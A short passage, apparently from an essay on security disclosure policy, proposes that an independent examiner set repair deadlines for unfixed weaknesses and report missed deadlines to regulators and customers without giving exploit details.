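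Unrepaired weaknesses are the hardest case for disclosure. Publishing them right away helps attackers, but agreeing to wait until they are repaired gives a company a reason never to make the repair. An independent examiner with access to the full plan could set a deadline for each repair. If the company missed it, the examiner could tell the regulator and the affected customers what kind of weakness remained without explaining how to exploit it.
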